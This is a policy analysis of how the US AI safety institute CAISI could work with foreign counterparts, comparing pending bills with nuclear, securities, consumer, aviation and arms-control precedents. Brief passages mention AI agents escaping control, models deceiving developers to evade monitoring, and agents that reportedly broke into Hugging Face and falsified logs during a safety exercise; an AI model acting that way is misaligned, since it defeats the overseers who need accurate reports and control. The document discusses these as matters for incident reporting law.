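Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries, but neither CAISI nor the UK AISI is a regulator. The AI Office can therefore obtain confidential information that its partners can't, and it's unclear whether it may share that information with the two institutes best placed to understand it.

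### A network for measuring AI

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among the founders. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The network is based on statements of intent and can't bind its members.

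Its main practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, or in how a provider hosts a model, can change the score. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, in July 2025, members tested AI agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

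An agreement that limits capabilities can't work without these exercises. Suppose two countries agree that a developer must stop when its model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and that the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will record a score of about 10 per cent. One that allows ten will record about 65 per cent, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. The same model would be well within the limit in one country and over it in the other, even if nobody cheated.

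The first two exercises showed that institutes can agree on methods. Because they used models that anyone could download, they did not show whether institutes can trust each other with a company's secrets.

### The American and British memorandum

The partnership between CAISI and the UK AISI has gone further. In their April 2024 memorandum, the two governments said they intended to share information about models' capabilities and risks, run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. Their 2025 technology memorandum again mentioned staff exchanges and better ways of measuring models.

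The institutes soon did more than the first memorandum required. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports in November and December 2024. Both developers had agreed to give both institutes access. The memorandum helped the institutes coordinate their testing but gave neither a right to access models.

By 2026 the UK AISI appeared to be contributing more to the partnership than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK AISI and none by CAISI. This evidence is suggestive, but developers choose what goes into these documents, and findings from CAISI's classified testing may stay secret.

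### An institute without a permanent head

CAISI has much less money and fewer staff than the UK AISI. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It reported that the UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, counted only the $10 million and put it at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on its institute, though most frontier developers are American.

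CAISI also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director as well. The administration has renamed the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although the bills in Congress use names abbreviated as CAISI.

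CAISI's advice had little influence on the most important decision of the year, the administration's export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies had a legal duty to heed CAISI.

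In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Congress began asking why in August. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

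Both views could be right for a foreign partner. A British official may prefer an American counterpart who can reach the president in an emergency. But the same official now has no published report against which to check CAISI's private statements, and has to wonder whether someone in the White House edited them first.

The UK AISI has no power over companies either, so the lack of legal authority can't explain the whole difference. Transformer attributes much of the institute's influence to its connections within government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These connections matter because an institute that can only advise needs powerful officials who want its advice.

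### What the House bill would permit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Section 5304(g) of the 16 June text would let the director "share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with a similar institute in another country, unless that country is a *foreign adversary*, a term that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, moves the clause to section 5304(h) and keeps the wording.

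The permission would make CAISI's existing partnerships harder to challenge, since a future official could no longer argue that Congress had never approved them. But it doesn't mention agreements, so the director would still have to follow the Commerce and State Departments' procedures before committing to anything significant. It also covers only "similar" institutes. The UK AISI clearly qualifies, unlike a foreign university. The EU AI Office tests models but also punishes companies, so lawyers could dispute whether it qualifies.

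The bill's permission to work with foreign institutes "does not apply" to those of foreign adversaries, but the bill doesn't forbid contact with them. Government lawyers could argue that the president may still use his own authority over diplomacy to send CAISI's engineers to meet Chinese experts. Opponents would answer that Congress chose which institutes CAISI could work with and deliberately left out China's. A cautious director would probably avoid such meetings unless the White House gave a written instruction.

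The exception also depends on where the first recipient is. If CAISI gave a testing method to Singapore's institute, this clause would not prevent Singapore from passing it to China. To prevent that, CAISI would have to ban onward sharing in its arrangement with each partner.

It is harder to tell whether CAISI could share a developer's confidential information with a foreign institute. Under subsection (e), the government could not make public what a developer tells CAISI unless the developer consents, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate that developer. The subsection doesn't mention foreign institutes, and it seems to allow a private message to the UK AISI, since that wouldn't make anything public. But the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authorisation. CAISI's lawyers would have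 to decide whether a general permission to "share information" is enough.

Developers would have their own objection, because the ban on regulatory use applies only to American governments. If CAISI sent a developer's report to the EU AI Office, the bill would not stop the Office from using it in an investigation. Developers share information with CAISI voluntarily, so those that foresaw this might share less. CAISI could ask each partner to accept the same ban before sharing, but a regulator may be unable to promise to ignore evidence of a breach. British testers, who don't regulate, could agree to this more easily.

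### What the Senate bill would lock away

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, treats company information much more strictly. It would direct CAISI to build test environments with allies and coordinate with institutions abroad. But when a company voluntarily provides content it considers confidential, access "shall be limited to the private sector person and the Center".

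Read literally, that sentence rules out the UK AISI, as well as the State Department, the intelligence agencies and every other part of the US government. The bill's next paragraph supports this reading, because it lets officials give other agencies and the public only aggregated information that doesn't identify the company. Few companies build frontier models, so even an anonymous account of an accident might reveal whose model was involved.

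This clause could make the 72-hour promise hard to keep. If a developer tells CAISI that one of its agents has escaped into computers in Britain and marks the report confidential, the clause appears to stop CAISI's staff from forwarding it to the British government, or even to the American diplomats who run the warning channel. Staff could send a general warning instead, if they could make it useful without identifying the developer.

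The bill isn't law, so no court has considered its wording, and a less strict reading is possible. The limit applies to content that a company *provided*. If CAISI finds a weakness in a model through its own tests, the finding arguably belongs to CAISI, not the company. A developer could object that the finding reveals how its model works. Agency lawyers usually prefer the interpretation that nobody will sue over, so CAISI would probably keep a disputed finding to itself.

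Companies could avoid the problem by leaving a document unmarked or sending it to both institutes. Large developers already deal directly with the UK AISI, so the clause might have little effect on routine tests. It would do the most damage when a company had a reason to keep an accident secret.

A second confidentiality clause, in Section 102, suggests that the drafters didn't intend every consequence of their wording. The section would create a testing programme run jointly by NIST and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and experience with weapons. But the clause limits access to confidential content to the company and NIST. Read literally, it would prevent the Energy Department's scientists from seeing the material they were supposed to help test.

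Strong protection is justified because companies will hand over an unreleased model only if they trust the institute to guard it. Congress could keep that trust and still allow warnings by adding an exception. It would let CAISI share confidential content with a named allied institute if the company agreed, or without agreement in an emergency. The ally would have to give the content equal protection and not pass it on.

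### Coalitions of the like-minded

Section 111 of the U.S. Senate's bill would require the head of NIST to seek alliances with like-minded governments. The alliances would serve mainly to spread technical standards developed in the United States, but members could also share data, expertise and advice on protecting models from attack.

Partners would need advanced science and technology, adequate intellectual property protection, safety standards and export controls. Kenya helped found the international network but might struggle to meet these conditions. The bill allows separate work with emerging economies, so the United States could still cooperate with Kenya outside a coalition.

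China could not join until the US Trade Representative reported that China was keeping the promises it made when it entered the World Trade Organization. The agency's recent reports describe China's record as poor. The condition also has little to do with AI, so China could adopt strict rules for frontier developers and still be excluded for subsidising its steel industry.

If the Trade Representative found that China complied, four senior officials would have to send Congress a report. It would explain why exchanging information served American security, what technology might leak, how they would address human rights and whether they could monitor China's commitments. These questions are much better than the trade test for deciding whether to cooperate on AI, but under the bill nobody has to answer them until China has passed that test.

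The exclusion applies only to these coalitions, so it wouldn't stop Bessent from negotiating with He Lifeng. Another clause might restrict the technical side of such talks, because it bars entities under the control or influence of China's government from CAISI's "resources". The bill doesn't define the word, which presumably covers computers and testing software and, on a strict reading, might also cover an engineer's time.

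Neither the House nor the Senate bill gives CAISI new enforcement powers. The director could promise to share a test with a foreign partner but couldn't promise that the developer would take part, fix a fault or delay a release.

### Where the bills stand

The Great American AI Act is a more ambitious draft bill of about 270 pages by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. It provides for coalitions of like-minded governments and expressly excludes China, according to FedScoop. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and CAISI would license the independent organisations that audit developers.

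| Proposal | Foreign work | Money for CAISI | How long the powers last | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Similar institutes, except in foreign adversaries | $20 million a year | 5 years | House Science Committee approved it |
| S. 3952 | Coalitions, without China until it meets its trade commitments | No figure in the section on CAISI | No end date for CAISI, 7 years for the joint testing programme | Introduced in February 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
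| Great American AI Act | Coalitions, without China | $100 million a year | 3 years | Its authors split the draft into 11 bills |

The House committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million insufficient and offered but later withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

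The time limits in the draft Great American AI Act could matter to foreign partners. An ally might spend two years agreeing on tests and security checks with CAISI, then see CAISI's powers end a year later. The draft's incident reporting would also be too slow for some agreements. Developers would have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to Roll Call, so a company could obey the law and still make the United States miss an agreement's 72-hour deadline.

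None of the bills that came out of the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped at that point to combine them for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both houses by then dies. Members can reintroduce it, but it has to go through committee again.

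Democrats will then hold both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bills could still pass, because H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 both have sponsors from each party. The exclusion of China could survive as easily as the rest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also describes strong support in both parties for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so Congress is unlikely to relax a restriction on contact.

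### Should American testers talk to Chinese ones?

The best argument for excluding China is that safety work can reveal dangerous or valuable information. A list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards helps its developer repair them, but anyone else could use it to break them. A good test for skill in designing viruses shows a weapons programme what to look for. Answers collected during testing could help a rival train its own model by distillation. The United States can't take such material back once an American official has given it to a Chinese institute.

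CAISI would also be an awkward partner for China. In 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones and discussed their effect on national security, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. H.R. 9363 would make such comparisons a regular duty. Chinese engineers may reasonably suspect that CAISI staff who ask about their safeguards are also measuring how far their models lag behind American ones.

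Working with China is also harder because it has no single government institute like the UK AISI. In 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart for foreign institutes. American officials would want to know which members could speak for the government and which worked with the military.

The argument for working with China is that the United States most needs credible information from the country it fears most. If the race is an assurance game, common tests are one way to convince each state that its rival will hold back. Tests agreed only among allies can't do this, because Washington isn't afraid of losing to Britain or Japan. Bessent wanted to compare testing methods with China in November 2026, and it would be odd for Congress to discourage the government's own specialists from joining him.

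Representatives Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley proposed a middle course in September. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* reports that their plan would remove legal barriers to narrowly defined talks between American and Chinese safety experts and authorise $100 million for CAISI. Subjects would include loss of control, major cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Participants could not share proprietary technology, sensitive security information or anything that would help distillation. The State and Commerce Departments would have to update Congress monthly on the negotiations.

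Liccardo argues that technical work has to start before political leaders can negotiate usefully. This is persuasive for verification, because leaders can't agree to check a limit that nobody knows how to measure. The plan's weakness is that safety and capability are hard to separate. Two experts could safely compare how many attempts a model gets in a test, but if one asked why the other's model had failed, a useful answer might reveal how its developer trained it.

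A precedent from the 1990s offers evidence both for and against this kind of contact. American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese ones on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and they held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The scientists had shown that they could cooperate on a narrow safety problem, but suspicion over other matters stopped their work.

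A blanket ban on working with China seems too broad for AI, but general permission to collaborate would be reckless. Congress could let CAISI exchange definitions, published test methods and incident warnings with China, and require written approval for anything else. The State Department could record each exchange for Congress to review. This would give the incident channel technical staff without making a Chinese institute an ordinary partner.

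### Can the same people test and negotiate?

More foreign work could make an institute less independent. Suppose CAISI finds a serious fault in a Chinese model a week before Trump and Xi are due to meet. A laboratory director would want to check the result and report it. A director who also had to maintain good relations with Beijing would have a reason to delay the report, and one whose president wanted to pressure Beijing would have a reason to exaggerate the fault.

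Developers might also cooperate less. They let testers examine unreleased models expecting the results to be used to improve safety. If they thought diplomats might exchange those results for trade concessions, they could withdraw access, and CAISI could not compel them to restore it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that CAISI should concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength (MeriTalk). He was talking about its domestic mission, but a narrower role would also keep it out of political bargaining.

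Keeping engineers out of negotiations is also risky, because diplomats might accept a definition with an obvious gap. Voluntary guidance on AI incidents, published by CAISI and two security agencies in October 2026, shows why the wording matters. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. This would cover an agent's attack on a hospital if the agent acted on its own initiative, but not if a criminal had told it to attack or tricked it with hidden instructions. A country that adopted the definition for an international warning channel would have to decide whether it also wanted warnings about deliberate attacks.

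Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, perhaps to the Department of Energy, War or State. At the State Department, CAISI would have the closest contact with negotiators but would probably be least protected from their influence. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience handling secrets, and is further from day-to-day diplomacy. Any move would disrupt a small staff that has already had several changes of leadership in one year.

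Dividing the work would be simpler. CAISI's engineers could design tests, exchange methods with foreign colleagues and tell negotiators what a proposed limit would mean in practice. The State Department or the Treasury would decide what to offer and sign any agreement. H.R. 9363 would move toward this arrangement by including the director in White House discussions of AI policy and letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

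Requiring CAISI to publish its methods, and a version of each result without dangerous details, would help keep the two roles apart because officials would find it harder to change a finding to suit a negotiation. H.R. 9363 lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations, and the substitute text of 22 June removes an earlier duty to publish standards and guidelines.

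## What powers do agencies in other fields have?

Congress has given several American agencies much clearer powers to work with foreign governments than it has given CAISI. These powers cover sales of nuclear technology, exchanges of evidence between regulators and reliance on foreign aircraft inspectors. For almost four decades, Congress also funded an agency that worked only on arms control.

### Nuclear energy: conditions set in advance

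The United States can't export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel without a *section 123 agreement*, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The secretary of state negotiates the agreement and assesses whether the partner could use American help for military purposes. The secretary of energy, whose department employs the nuclear scientists, gives technical help and must agree to the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and nuclear exports, adds its own recommendations. The president must find in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to security.

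No law gives the Commerce Department a comparable right to refuse an AI agreement, although CAISI's engineers may be the first to notice that a term can't be measured. The Circular 175 procedure already requires interested agencies to clear a proposal, but a president in a hurry could override an internal procedure more easily than a statute.

Congress also wrote nine conditions into the act. A partner without nuclear weapons must, among other things:

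- let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor all its peaceful nuclear activities
- use nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose
- keep the material physically secure
- get American consent before enriching the material, reprocessing it or passing it on
- return material and equipment on request if it tests a nuclear device or ends IAEA monitoring.

The duty to accept monitoring lasts for as long as the partner holds the material, even if the agreement itself has ended.

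The president then consults two congressional committees for 30 days, and Congress has another 60 days to review the text. An agreement that meets every condition can take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Since the president can veto that resolution, opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses to block the agreement. If the president has exempted the partner from any condition, the agreement can take effect only if Congress enacts a resolution in favour.

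*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) reports that none of the agreements now in force uses the president's exemption. Congress passed a special law in 2006 that waived some requirements for India, which has nuclear weapons and has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress then approved the agreement with India in 2008.

Congress approved a first nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president reported on China's non-proliferation policies and certified that China would use the exports only for peaceful purposes. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and licensing became possible that March, more than twelve years after the agreement. A second agreement with China runs until 2045, and one with Russia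 until 2041.

A nuclear cooperation agreement allows exports but does not guarantee them, because each export still needs a licence or other authorisation. In October 2018, the Trump administration restricted nuclear exports to China while leaving the agreement with China in force.

The US secretary of energy can settle details of a nuclear agreement, such as storage or security, in a *subsequent arrangement* without reopening the agreement, often after publishing a notice and waiting 15 days. India and the United States signed one in 2010 to govern two new reprocessing plants, including security inspections by American officials. Two national AI institutes could use a similar procedure to update a list of dangerous capabilities.

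Another section of the U.S. Code allows officials to share secret data on health and safety, civilian reactors and several other subjects with a section 123 partner, but forbids them to share anything about designing or making atomic weapons. A law on AI could also set limits by subject, allowing officials to share incident reports but not training methods, though an honest incident report may describe those methods.

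The nuclear rules work partly because nuclear material is physical. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare the total with a country's records. They also know what amount matters, since the IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a computer file, so a partner that returned them could secretly keep a copy. Conditions on storage, resale and return would suit AI chips better, although a chip's owner can still rent out its computing power over the internet.

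### Regulators that investigate for each other

AI institutes mostly want to exchange information, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has broad powers to do so. Since 1988 it has been able to use its own power to demand documents and testimony when investigating on behalf of a foreign securities regulator, even if the conduct under investigation would be legal in the United States. It must consider whether the other regulator will help it in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest.

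The SEC can also hand over its own files if the recipient shows a need for them and promises to keep them confidential. These powers have no expiry date.

More than 120 securities regulators use a common non-binding memorandum from 2002. A regulator can join only after showing that its national law allows it to obtain and share evidence. This test is also useful for partners in AI agreements, because an institute that can't legally collect information will have little to share, even if it promises to.

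China's securities regulator joined in 2007, but for years Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from seeing the working papers of firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would stop trading in these companies after three years without inspections. The two sides agreed on access in August 2022. By December, inspectors from an American audit board that the SEC oversees had worked in Hong Kong and examined complete files from two audit firms.

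China accepted something close to foreign inspection of private companies' records after refusing became expensive. The United States might seek similar inspections of AI developers in exchange for access to chips or customers. But China would probably resist more strongly, because an unreleased model is more sensitive than financial records.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, gained its powers to share evidence with foreign agencies from the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. Before that, it could give confidential evidence only to other American enforcers. A foreign agency can now receive such evidence if it certifies that it will keep the material confidential and use it only against fraud, deception or other practices substantially similar to those the FTC polices. The act excludes competition cases and countries that the State Department has found to repeatedly support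 terrorism.

By June 2023 the FTC had answered 175 requests from 43 agencies in 20 countries, according to the FTC (2023). It had also issued more than 140 legal demands for evidence on behalf of foreign agencies. One of its best-known joint cases followed a 2015 data breach at Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating website with 36 million users. The FTC used the act to share information with the Canadian and Australian privacy regulators, and they contributed to its investigation. All three agencies settled with the company.

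Some foreign agencies can help the FTC only under a binding agreement. A clause of *Additional powers of Commission* lets the FTC negotiate and conclude such an agreement, in its own name or that of the United States, if the secretary of state approves beforehand, oversees the talks and approves the final text. This allows a technical agency to make binding commitments without running its own foreign policy. H.R. 9363, the House bill that would let CAISI share information with similar institutes, has no comparable clause.

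The FTC could already use its powers in some AI cases. If a developer lied to customers about its safety tests, the FTC could send the evidence to a British consumer regulator. It probably couldn't send the evidence to the UK AISI, because the recipient must have law enforcement or investigative authority. It would also struggle to help the EU AI Office investigate a developer that had failed to assess a catastrophic risk, unless American consumer law prohibited something similar. The SEC's rule would suit AI better, because it doesn't require the two countries' laws to match.

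The SAFE WEB Act doesn't exclude China, but the FTC has no working partnership there. The FTC (2026) told Congress that consumers reported 42,972 cases of fraud from China in the two years to June 2025. In 2024 China's market regulator proposed a memorandum on sharing information and helping with enforcement, but nothing followed. The FTC had no direct contact with Russian agencies in the same two years.

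The FTC's powers are also temporary. Congress has extended the act twice, most recently until 30 September 2027 through *Public Law 116–173* (2020). If the act expires, a clause reproduced in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 116-351* (2019) would make the law read as if the act had never existed. The act also protects the confidentiality of evidence from abroad, so documents that a foreign agency supplied years earlier could lose that protection. The FTC asked Congress to make the act permanent in 2023 and again in January 2026.

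### Relying on another country's inspectors

In aviation, one country can accept another's safety checks instead of repeating them. The State Department negotiates a *bilateral aviation safety agreement* with the other government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its foreign counterpart then write technical procedures that set out whose tests each will accept. They can revise these procedures without renegotiating the agreement.

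Under federal rules, the FAA can approve a foreign aircraft design if the United States has an aviation safety agreement with the aircraft's home country and that country's authority certifies that it has tested the design against the applicable American requirements. One of the few conditions Congress set in advance is that the FAA may not transfer responsibility for overseeing an aircraft to a country that fails to meet its international safety obligations. The United States made aviation safety agreements with Russia in 1998 and China in 2005.

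This trust helped the unsafe Boeing 737 MAX enter service around the world. The FAA certified it in March 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees, and European and other authorities relied largely on the FAA's judgement. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

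After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, then reviewed the certification together. They reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated the software as a complete system in its certification documents.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Europe's aviation regulator did its own review and took ten weeks longer. China's regulator approved the changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023, though trade tensions may explain part of that delay. The aviation agreements remained in force, but the European regulator said it would examine more of Boeing's later designs itself. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers in December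 2020.

AI institutes could repeat this mistake. If Britain accepted CAISI's assessment of a model, and CAISI had accepted the developer's, two governments would appear to have checked a model that only its developer had tested. An agreement to rely on each other's work should require each institute to disclose which tests it ran itself and which results it took from the developer.

Aviation authorities can also rely on one another because they have decades of accident data and similar standards, such as the standard that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a model escaping human control, and developers update models far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft. For now, institutes could accept each other's test results, with the right to repeat any test, but should decide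 for themselves whether a model is safe.

### An agency for arms control

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was a small, separate body with its own technical staff and a legal role in negotiations. President Kennedy signed the law that created it in September 1961. ACDA's director advised the president directly on arms control but worked under the secretary of state. The same law also limits the military promises a president can make without Congress.

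The agency did research, managed negotiations and prepared for verification. In 1967 it worked with the Defense Department on a field test of whether inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads. Closer inspection made the inspectors' judgments more accurate but exposed more secret design details. Officials could study this problem before promising another country anything. CAISI could likewise test ways to check an AI training run before diplomats offered to allow such checks.

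ACDA's directors also led negotiations. William Foster headed the American side in the talks that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gerard Smith led the American delegation in the talks with the Soviet Union that produced the 1972 treaty on missile defences and a temporary limit on missile launchers. Until 1998, ACDA's director also wrote the assessment of weapons risks for each section 123 agreement, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

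ACDA's legal role did not guarantee it influence. While Smith was negotiating with Soviet diplomats, President Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger worked out a central compromise through a private channel that Smith didn't know about. After the 1972 agreements, conservative senators complained that the United States had given away too much. The Nixon administration then cut the agency's budget by about a third and replaced much of its senior staff.

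Supporters of merging ACDA into the State Department argued that the two duplicated each other's work, and that arms control belonged with the rest of foreign policy now that the Cold War was over. President Clinton also had a political reason to support the merger. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish several foreign affairs agencies, and Clinton needed his cooperation to get a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton announced the plan on 18 April 1997, and the Senate approved the convention six days later. Congress passed the merger law in 1998, and ACDA closed the following spring.

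The merger put technical staff and diplomats under one secretary, which probably made them easier to coordinate. But it removed an official who could take an unwelcome assessment to the president without first persuading the secretary of state. An AI version of ACDA would also have more trouble getting information, because ACDA could get information about weapons from other parts of the government, while private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models.

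### Which powers would suit AI?

| Model | Who negotiates | What officials may share | What Congress fixes beforehand | Can rivals be partners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | State Department, with the Energy Department's concurrence | Reactors, fuel and secret data on listed civilian subjects | Nine conditions and a review period | Yes, including China and Russia |
| SEC | The SEC, for non-binding memoranda | Its files and evidence it gathers for a foreign regulator | Confidentiality, and a duty to consider reciprocity and the public interest | Yes, including China |
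| FTC | The FTC, with the secretary of state's approval if the agreement is binding | Confidential evidence in consumer cases | Confidentiality, similar laws, excluded countries and an expiry date | China legally could be, but no partnership exists |
| Aviation | State Department for the agreement, FAA for the procedures | Designs, test results and approvals | Little beyond basic safety conditions | Yes, including China and Russia |
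| ACDA | Its director or another official chosen by the president | Whatever the government authorised for each negotiation | The agency's role and limits on military promises | Yes, chiefly the Soviet Union |

The nuclear model is the best way to divide the work on a binding AI agreement. The State Department could negotiate, while the Commerce Department, advised by CAISI, would have to agree to the technical terms. Congress could set conditions in advance and require its own approval for any exception.

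The conditions for joining an AI coalition should concern AI. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires China to make promises about the nuclear technology it receives, but the Senate's S. 3952 would make China's place in AI coalitions depend on its trade record. A better law would base membership on whether a partner can keep material secret, has the legal power to report incidents and will not pass information on.

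A certification like the SAFE WEB Act's would fill a gap in CAISI's proposed sharing powers. Before receiving a developer's confidential information, a foreign institute would certify that it will keep the material secret and use it only for agreed safety work. Developers would then know the terms before sharing anything.

A law could require officials to consider reciprocity for routine exchanges but not for emergencies. CAISI could reasonably refuse to share a new testing method with an institute that never shares its own. But it would be dangerous to withhold a warning about an escaped agent because China had ignored an earlier one, since the agent could damage computers in both countries.

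Under a 1977 law, ACDA also had to tell Congress how well the United States could verify proposed arms agreements. CAISI could prepare a similar report on any proposed AI limit, stating what inspectors could measure, what they would miss and how quickly a new training method might make their measurements useless. The report would be most valuable when its findings were unwelcome, so CAISI should send it directly to Congress.

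An expiry date makes sense for powers over such a fast-moving technology because it forces Congress to review them. The SAFE WEB Act's expiry date puts old secrets at risk, but Congress could avoid this by continuing to protect any information that officials exchanged before the deadline. Section 123 offers a model, since a partner's duties under it outlast the agreement.

Copying these rules would still leave CAISI weaker than the SEC or the FTC. Both can force a company to hand over records and then send them abroad, while CAISI has only the information that developers choose to give it. Even a very broad power to share information would not help CAISI warn another country about an accident that a developer had not disclosed.

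## What powers does a country need to keep its promise?

A government that makes a promise about AI to another country is mostly promising how private companies will behave, so it needs powers over its own developers before it can safely make that promise.

How much power it needs depends on the promise. A government could promise to report serious incidents, to test the most capable models before release, or to limit the largest training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data:

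| Power | To report incidents | To test models before release | To limit training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | Accident reports and the logs behind them | Training details, earlier test results and release plans | Chip inventories and records of what each data centre ran |
| Gain access | To logs and staff after an accident | To the model, with its safeguards reduced | To data centres, including rented ones |
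| License or halt work | Only to contain an accident | To delay or refuse a release | To refuse permission for a run, or stop one under way |
| Protect secrets | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet | The model's weights and the test questions | Code, data and training methods |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Only for a disputed accident | Only if the other country wants to run its own tests | Almost certainly |
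| Punish breaches | Hiding or delaying a report | Releasing an untested model, or submitting a different one for testing | Running a secret project or moving chips without permission |

Reporting is the easiest promise for a government to keep, but officials who can't examine a company's logs have to rely on what the company tells them. A promise to test models means little unless officials can also delay a release, because a developer could otherwise release a model right after an alarming result. A limit on training is the hardest promise to keep because officials have to act before a product exists.

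### Reporting accidents

No federal law specifically requires American frontier developers to report AI accidents, and several states have acted first, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. The reports go to state offices, so if a federal official had promised to warn China within 72 hours of an accident's discovery, the official could hear about it too late even if the company obeyed both laws.

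A federal duty to report incidents would also need to define "incident" carefully. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, counts losing control of a model as an incident. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The exception is sensible, because researchers often provoke deception on purpose. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs during a safety exercise, and a developer might try to use the exception to leave that out of its report.

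### Voluntary tests before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to build a system for testing models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to Mondaq (2026).

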